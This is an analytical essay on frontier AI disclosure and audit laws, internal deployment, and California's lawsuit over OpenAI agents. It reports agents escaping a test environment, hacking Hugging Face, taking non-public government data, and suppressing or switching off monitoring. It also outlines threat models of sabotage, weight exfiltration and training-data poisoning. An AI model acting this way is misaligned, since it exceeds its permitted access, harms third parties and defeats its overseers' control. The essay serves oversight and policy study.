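Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year from January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent in auditing and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It is entitled to whatever materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has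 published under the Act. But the developer may make the auditor work on the developer's premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. It also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state has no clear right to the unredacted report, because the Act gives state officials access only to a report "with redactions". The National Law Review's summary, however, describes full reports going to those officials.

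A compliance audit would catch a developer that promised outside testing and skipped it. It would do much less about a developer that promised only to consider such testing, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its own standards, not whether those standards are high enough. A company with weak commitments could therefore receive a favourable audit.

Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while the researchers who do may lack audit experience or enough independence from the developers. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required third-party audits, but legislators dropped the requirement from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE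 Act)*.

### The accord and the federal bills

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which carries no legal penalty for violations. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

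State law may nevertheless give the accord some force. A large developer that wrote these commitments into its framework would have to keep them. California also already prohibits misleading statements about how such a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a false public claim that an outside auditor was checking its safety measures could count as one, even if the commitments weren't in its framework.

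Congress is considering stronger measures. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill takes most of its structure from the state laws, including a published framework, transparency reports, a 72-hour incident deadline and an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois. It would also close several gaps in those laws. Theft of weights or loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was injured. The government would receive unredacted copies of published documents. Penalties would apply to every frontier developer and could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued.

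The largest change is that an under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for what a framework must contain, so a company could no longer set its own minimum. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. This organisation would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. It could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

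The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is not necessarily strict, because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use that benefit to justify a considerable chance of disaster. The estimates of both benefit and risk would also be guesses.

Two other proposals are before Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the FRONTIER Act covers one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from the same two representatives. The AI Kill Switch Act goes well beyond disclosure. According to the National Law Review, it would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so if a system was capable of catastrophic harm.

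Congress has not yet overridden the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. According to the National Law Review, the FRONTIER Act is meant to create a uniform national standard, so it would probably displace at least some of the state rules. California and New York can already accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of their own. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its whole Act, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

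### How much should the law prescribe?

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues for light rules that apply only to the largest developers. These companies would have to publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and it would be illegal for them to lie about their compliance. Anthropic argues that agreed safety standards could take months or years to develop, and that rigid government rules would do harm because evaluation methods go out of date within months. In its view, disclosure could start at once and would help legislators decide whether to do more. A legal duty would also stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful.

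Anthropic already had a framework of this kind, so its proposal would have required little new work from it, while rivals without one would have had to do the work Anthropic had already done. Anthropic's advantage doesn't make its argument wrong. SB 53 contains most of what Anthropic asked for and also requires incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models.

People who want binding standards object that disclosure leaves the most important decision to the company. A developer could report that its model gives substantial help with biological weapons, explain that its framework permits release anyway, and still comply fully with SB 53. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but they didn't require developers to take it. Tests go out of date quickly, which is a good reason not to write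 particular tests into a statute. It is a weaker argument against a rule like the one in the FRONTIER Act, where an agency can update the requirements each year.

Because the three states copied much of their laws from one another, the practical burden of complying with all three looks modest for now, though opponents of state rules worry about a patchwork of different laws. Latham & Watkins expect that a developer which already complies in California and New York will need only small adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

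A stronger objection, which similar wording doesn't answer, is that the strictest state tends to set the rules for the whole country, including for people who had no vote on them, because a developer can't easily run one safety programme for Illinois and another for Texas. Illinois's audit requirement will probably apply nationwide in practice from 2028. A federal law would solve this problem, but if it overrode state laws and required less, developers would have to disclose less than they do now.

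## Should disclosure begin before a model is released?

The American state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, argues that a company can endanger the public before release, just by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. For most products, disclosure at release would be early enough, just as a crash test protects a car's buyers as long as it happens before the car goes on sale. METR thinks developers of powerful AI should, like researchers who study dangerous pathogens, have to take strict precautions long before anyone makes a product from their work.

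### Risks before release

A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as the developer has trained it. METR points out that training is harder to undo than internal use or release. A company can stop its staff from using a model or withdraw it from sale, but the weights still exist. Even a report on the first day of internal use may therefore come too late to expose weak security before a theft.

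A company can also lose control of a model that only its own staff use. METR's examples are an agent that sabotages further research, copies its weights to outside computers or recruits human supporters. Charnock and colleagues add that a model working on AI research could slip exploitable flaws into code or poison its successor's training data. Some harm has already happened without any customer's involvement. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test.

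AI could also speed up AI research without outsiders noticing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, calls this a potential source of "major strategic surprise". METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much outsiders miss if they see only released models. Between August and October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An Anthropic system card had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models.

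The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the unreleased models settle a real dispute. From the public models alone, a sceptic could still have claimed that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

### Three possible triggers

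Public release is the easiest trigger to enforce, because everyone can see when it happens. Companies already test models and write system cards at that point, which is also when customers need the information. But launches are rushed. If a document can hold up a launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time even if its quality suffers, and safety researchers will have less time for work that may matter more. Where no law sets a deadline, the document may come late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

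Requiring disclosure only at release also makes releasing a model more burdensome than keeping it internal. A developer that mainly wants a model for its own research might hold it back for longer, which would leave outsiders knowing even less. Staff may also start to think of an unreleased model as safe because no rule applies to it yet.

If disclosure were due at the start of internal deployment, outsiders would learn about a model before the company had used it much. METR wants developers at least to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and a duty to report could build on those tests. But this deadline could make the rush worse, because each day's delay would keep the company's own researchers from using their best tool. The start of internal deployment is also hard to define, because a developer might give an early version to ten engineers, train it further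 and then give it to everyone at the company. Companies would also resist disclosing unreleased models to the public, including their rivals.

Reporting on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter, avoids most of the rush because no launch has to wait for the report. A regulator can also spot a missing report without knowing that a particular model exists. The report can cover the whole company, including models it never releases and work not tied to any one model. METR has moved towards this approach in its own assessments. It planned periodic reviews of each company as a whole in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) and piloted the idea with four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

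If reports are due on fixed dates, a model may be in use for weeks before anyone reports on it. Until then, outsiders have to judge it by evidence about its predecessor. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards have some margin, for instance if they would be adequate for any model it might plausibly train in the next six months, but it becomes less reasonable as progress speeds up. If Anthropic really is moving twice as fast as before, a three-month gap between reports now covers as much progress as a six-month gap used to.

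Charnock and colleagues would combine two of the triggers by having a developer report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The report could be short if little had changed. The developer would have to judge what counts as significant, though, and Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent changes could again lead to rushed or careless reports.

### Four months of internal use

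Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally on 1 March and releases it on 1 July. In mid-May, the developer starts having the model edit the code that trains its successor, and people no longer check every change. The table shows what outsiders would learn from each trigger on its own, assuming every report covers internal use.

| Trigger | First report | News of the model's new job | If the company never releases the model |
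|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1 July, after 122 days of internal use | 1 July | Outsiders learn nothing |
| Start of internal deployment | 1 March | None, because the report came before the change | Outsiders still have the report of 1 March |
| Fixed dates at the end of each quarter | 31 March, after 30 days of internal use | 30 June, about six weeks after the change | Reports continue each quarter |

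A report at the start of internal deployment gives the earliest warning, but it is out of date by May. Reporting on fixed dates gives a later first warning but is better at catching later changes. The delay depends on when internal use begins. If it had begun on 1 April, the first report would have come 90 days later. A model used internally for four months will always be in use on at least one quarterly date, but one used for only two months would reach release without a report about a third of the time. The combined rule would produce a report on 1 March and another in May, provided the developer considered the new job a significant change.

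Under California's current law, the public would learn of this model on 1 July. State officials might learn something earlier, because large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, usually each quarter.

Charnock and colleagues point out that California's law doesn't specify what information about internal deployment a developer must disclose in these summaries. A summary could describe the risk as low without revealing what tasks the model performs or how long it works unsupervised. The duty to submit summaries also depends on revenue, so an independent start-up that used a very capable model only internally and sold nothing would not have to submit one.

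The published frameworks must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight, but the laws set no minimum for what a company promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If he is right, California can do little to enforce the framework on internal use.

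The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer's report on a model to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The Code also covers serious incidents throughout the model's life. But a report about one model can miss research that the company does with several others.

### What to disclose, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues list fifteen questions that a developer should answer about its internally deployed models. They want high-level answers in a public report and more sensitive details in private reports to regulators or trusted evaluators such as METR.

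Four of the questions are about capabilities: how the internal model is related to the company's public models, how it scores on benchmarks relevant to AI research, what share of the computing power for running models internally it uses, and in which areas it is well ahead of the public models. The company could tell auditors and regulators how the models are related, then tell the public after a short delay, since the answer might reveal a new training run. It could publish a rough summary of the model's share of computing power, or report it only in private if the figure might push rivals to race.

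A developer would also make three disclosures about use: what tasks the model does, whether it typically works for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The public could learn that the model writes code or generates training data, while trusted outsiders would learn exactly where the company uses it and how much freedom it has.

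On safety, the company would explain what protections it has, how it has tried to defeat them, and how the model scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor it. The company can usually publish its general methods for training a model to behave well, because they reveal little sensitive information. Details of a particular monitor are riskier to publish and belong in a private report.

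The remaining five questions are about governance:

- which uses the company prohibits
- what rules and reporting channels its staff have
- which model behaviours it watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how it reviews its practices
- roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are

The last of these matters because a few insiders could misuse a powerful system in secret. Charnock and colleagues admit that having to publish such answers might discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. Confidential reports would reduce public embarrassment, but the company would still worry about what a regulator might think.

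If a company won't answer every question, the proposal is to start with four items: the behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses, the gap between its internal and public models, its safety measures, and the share of training changes that a human reviews. Only the last requires a number, so a company could answer the rest in generalities. The short list omits the share of computing power, which may be one of the better signs that a company is automating its research.

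Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wanted more of the information to be public. They disagreed about SB 1047, but in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) they set out four measures they both supported. Under the first, a developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. It wouldn't have to explain how it had achieved the capability, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. OpenAI came close to this in August 2026, when it warned about Astra weeks before the model's release.

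Kokotajlo and Ball also want companies to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and a "safety case" arguing that their internal models won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact the safety case and wouldn't need a regulator to approve it. The fourth measure is protection for whistleblowers. Kokotajlo and Ball ask for less information about daily internal use than Charnock and colleagues do, but believe that democratic debate about AI is impossible if the public doesn't know what companies are building.

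METR's 2025 post is more cautious about timing. METR compares a dangerous capability to a newly found software flaw, which a responsible researcher doesn't announce immediately, and accepts that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. It asks developers to publish their policies on when to scale up, when to disclose dangerous capabilities and how to limit the risks of internal use.

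Requiring disclosure when a model reaches a capability threshold would produce fewer and more important announcements than requiring it on a fixed schedule. But safety plans tend to have only a few broad thresholds, so a model could improve a great deal without crossing one. A developer that didn't test its model might also never learn that it had crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's index of automated research

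In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily published figures on its internal use of AI that weren't tied to any model release. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research and development work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research group, ranging from work without AI to work without people. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and didn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

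Anthropic also answered some of Charnock and colleagues' questions about oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. The monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. Readers can see from these figures how often the monitors intervened, but not how often they missed something.

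Anthropic's own models made the ratings in the index, using internal records such as Slack messages, and may have misjudged how much of the work Claude led. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic would like other developers to publish comparable figures, but there is no standard method yet, so 40% at one company might mean less automation than 26% at another. Raj's *AI is now building AI* notes that Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor key metrics.

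An outside review by METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research. According to the review, a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, and the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

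METR's findings in November closely resemble that possibility. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate of progress were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Staff said AI mainly assisted them and seldom contributed on its own. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

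Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what caused the speedup would show other developers how to go faster too.

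## Have the disclosure rules been obeyed, and to what effect?

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published documents on how they manage catastrophic risks. When California began requiring such documents the following month, the leading frontier developers therefore had to do little that was new. It is harder to tell whether the documents are informative and true, and hardest to tell whether they have changed how companies behave.

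### What the published documents contain

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers regularly count how many of 100 indicators of openness each developer satisfies. The indicators include disclosures about training data, computing power and use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall in the average partly reflects changes to some indicators and the addition of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

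Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects. The big frontier developers mostly scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to score near the top. The index measures openness in general, and much of what it counts has little to do with catastrophic risk, so IBM's score of 95 should not be read as a safety rating.

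*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the twelve companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, which researchers at SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accept that industries with decades of practice would do better. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting practices their peers already use.

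Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without measurable definitions. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do and few actual safeguards. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Several also measured their risk relative to competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

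SaferAI scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do. The scores date from just before SB 53 took effect, which makes them a useful baseline. A second round would be hard to interpret, because a cautious company might delete some commitments now that California can enforce them, and so score lower without changing its conduct. The researchers had already found that some commitments became weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

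### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

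Another case took much longer to come out. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The BBC and the New York Times were reporting on it by 23 September.

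The table compares these dates with three legal time limits, as if each had applied. It uses the date OpenAI first told anyone outside the company.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| First disclosure | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| Delay after the incident | 8 days | 72 to 101 days |
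| Delay after OpenAI learned of it | 1 day | 10 to 40 days |
| California: 15 days | Within the limit | Within the limit only if OpenAI learned of it on or after 26 August |
| EU Code: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Within the limit | Too late |
| New York, from 2027: 72 hours | Within the limit | Too late |

OpenAI does well against the disclosure deadlines for the Hugging Face attack because they run from when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI was slow to find out. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. If that is right, poor monitoring delayed both the discovery and the start of any legal deadline. A shorter deadline wouldn't fix this, because the law would also have to require monitoring. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety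 laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and testing.

The American deadlines probably didn't apply to either incident. New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force, and SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in California only if it causes death or injury, and Hugging Face reported only that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

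California could still rely on the part of the definition that covers a model deceiving its developer. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, because OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. But the state would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. That looks closer to what the legislators had in mind, at least if an agent did so deceptively.

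The EU's five-day reporting limit applies whether or not anyone is injured, but it is unclear how the Code of Practice applies to experimental models that nobody in Europe could buy. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because incident reports to the EU's AI Office and to California are confidential.

### California takes OpenAI to court

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a provision on public nuisance, meaning harm to rights that a whole community or many of its members share. Both laws are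 older than SB 53, which the page does not cite.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had deliberately removed safeguards from those models and wasn't watching them properly. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies, and that a swarm of its agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. For the nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on any false statement, California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value.

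OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported the 80 cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some of the unpublished cases may have been trivial, but on 16 September OpenAI had adopted a framework for disclosing such events, promising to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That promise should have covered many of the minor cases.

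The state also says it can't establish how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has obstructed its investigation. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office thinks the known attacks may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

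OpenAI replied that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Their disclosures may make the lawsuit look selective, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

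California is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each customer it found OpenAI had misled. Even so, an order about testing would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

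No court has ruled on any of this yet. If the case goes forward, the state may be able to obtain internal records that would show whether OpenAI's public assurances were true.

### Other attempts at enforcement

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). The group argued that under the framework this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

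This dispute shows why SaferAI's complaints about vague language matter. Because OpenAI wrote the framework itself, it could offer a plausible reading under which it had complied. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for these violations, so an outside group can't take the matter to court.

Private groups have instead turned to the Unfair Competition Law, which Public Citizen and three other organisations used in November 2026 to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several developers, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's vote-count data from behind a paywall. News reports attribute both to Anthropic's models. The groups are asking for court orders rather than damages. Their case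 makes it harder to argue that only OpenAI faces legal trouble, though Bonta's lawsuit still concerns OpenAI alone.

The European Commission can demand information without first going to court. It sent information requests in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. A request is not a finding of wrongdoing, but the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer. That gives companies a reason to be more forthcoming than California says OpenAI has been.

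### The first year of SB 53

In their Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a system that California is still building. The state has yet to settle how detailed a framework should be, which companies such policies should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. They say California must also ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem because it was the best-known AI incident of the year, yet it apparently fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

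Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organizations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project, has joined OpenAI.

Outsiders can count frameworks and system cards, but until California publishes its first annual summary of incident reports in 2027, they can't tell how many companies filed their confidential reports on time or what officials did with those reports.

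### What made companies disclose?

Much of what the public learned about OpenAI's agents in 2026 seems to have come out for reasons other than the disclosure statutes. OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent about the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it. The figure of 80 came from the attorney general's investigation. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed other escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

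Political pressure was building at the same time. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that wanted answers about the attack. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and OpenAI published its technical report two days later. A detailed report takes longer than two days to write, so the subpoena can't have prompted OpenAI to start it, but the prospect of investigations may have affected how much OpenAI included.

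In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The announcement came just after California sued, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connected it to the White House accord. Negotiating access to a company's internal systems takes time, so the lawsuit probably didn't prompt the talks. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the voluntary accord did more to bring about these agreements than SB 53, which doesn't require outside evaluation.

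OpenAI also says it has responded to the attack by changing how it tests models, with more isolated environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The attack itself is the most likely cause of these changes, though the publicity must have made it harder to do nothing.

The duty to publish may have had less visible effects. A confidential report to the state could have led a company to fix a problem that outsiders never heard about. Published assurances also give a prosecutor something to compare with a company's conduct, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Bonta drew on OpenAI's disclosures for his complaint. Other developers may conclude that candour is dangerous, or that the real danger is partial candour, since the gap between 27 and 80 is one of the most damaging parts of the case.

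To separate these causes, researchers would need to know when each incident happened, when the company noticed it, and when the regulator and the public found out. They would also need to know what prompted each disclosure, such as a legal deadline, a victim's complaint, a journalist's question or a subpoena. If the statutes speed up disclosure, companies are likely to report incidents just inside the legal definition sooner than similar ones just outside it. New York's 72-hour limit will provide a test in January 2027. If it works, delays should shorten for the incidents it covers and stay much the same for the rest. With so few companies, though, one large scandal could easily hide the effect.

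Changes in conduct would be harder to measure. A rise in reported escapes could mean that agents escape more often, that companies run more tests, or that companies notice more of the escapes that happen. Researchers would need to know how many training and test runs each company ran and how many of them it monitored. It would also help to know what share of escapes a company found before a victim or an outside researcher did. California could calculate that share for OpenAI if it obtained the full records of the 80 incidents.

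## How much can an outside auditor establish?

California is suing OpenAI partly over whether the company told the truth about how it tested its models. An outside auditor can answer a question like that earlier and without a court, because the company agrees to the inspection. How much the auditor can establish depends on the claim being checked, the access the company gives, and whether the company or its model is hiding something.

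### From a claim to a conclusion

An auditor can't check a developer's claim that it "closely supervises" its internal coding agents, because almost any arrangement could count as close supervision. The auditor first has to get the developer to commit to a more exact claim, such as "An automated monitor checks every action by our coding agents before it takes effect, and the agents can't switch the monitor off."

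The auditor then decides what would refute the claim. A single logged action without a matching check would refute the first half, and an agent disabling the monitor would refute the second. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, measures and pass marks before there are results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the findings.

To look for such failures, the auditor needs the agents' logs, the monitor's logs, and a copy of an agent with its usual permissions. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations to date haven't included access to developers' live internal systems. Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as auditors in other fields do.

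With access, the auditor can check a random sample of actions against the monitor's records, tell an agent to try to disable the monitor, and ask engineers what happens when the monitor crashes. The auditor must also confirm that the monitor it tested is the one in daily use. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, and the final report should record any objections that remain.

An auditor's conclusion might read: "We sampled 5,000 actions from two of the company's six agent platforms in March, and all had a matching check. Our attempts to disable the monitor failed. We didn't examine the other four platforms, and we took the company's word that its logs were complete." This is less comforting than "closely supervised", but readers can see what it covers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit protocol that produces a restricted claim like this instead of a score.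 *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) builds the limits into the rating. Its lowest rating means that the auditor had too little access, and a single such gap gives the whole system that rating, so a company can't improve its result by withholding unfavorable information.

### Right about the system, wrong about the company

An audit can be correct about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

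Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer runs many models, including research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than any product it sells. An audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 could have been accurate and still missed the test environment from which its agents escaped in July.

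Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after the audit. An auditor might approve a model in March, and in April the company might give it web access or loosen a filter that had blocked too many harmless requests. The weights are the same, so the company can truthfully say this is the audited model, but it may behave quite differently.

Non-compositional safety means that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. For example, a model may refuse a user's request to plan a break-in to a computer network. If a company puts the same model into software that divides the break-in into twenty small steps, the model may carry out every step because none looks harmful alone. Conversely, strong outside controls can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

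The last form, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public product with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed, so a thief can bypass the protections that impressed the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, an auditor has to examine all of a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and the people and rules that govern them. That takes far more time and access than testing one product.

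### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit supports rather than how safe a company is. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The levels differ partly in how much of a model the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access covers all of them, including the weights and the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network. Even black-box access at AAL-1 is more than customers get, because the auditor can try several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and turn off its filters.

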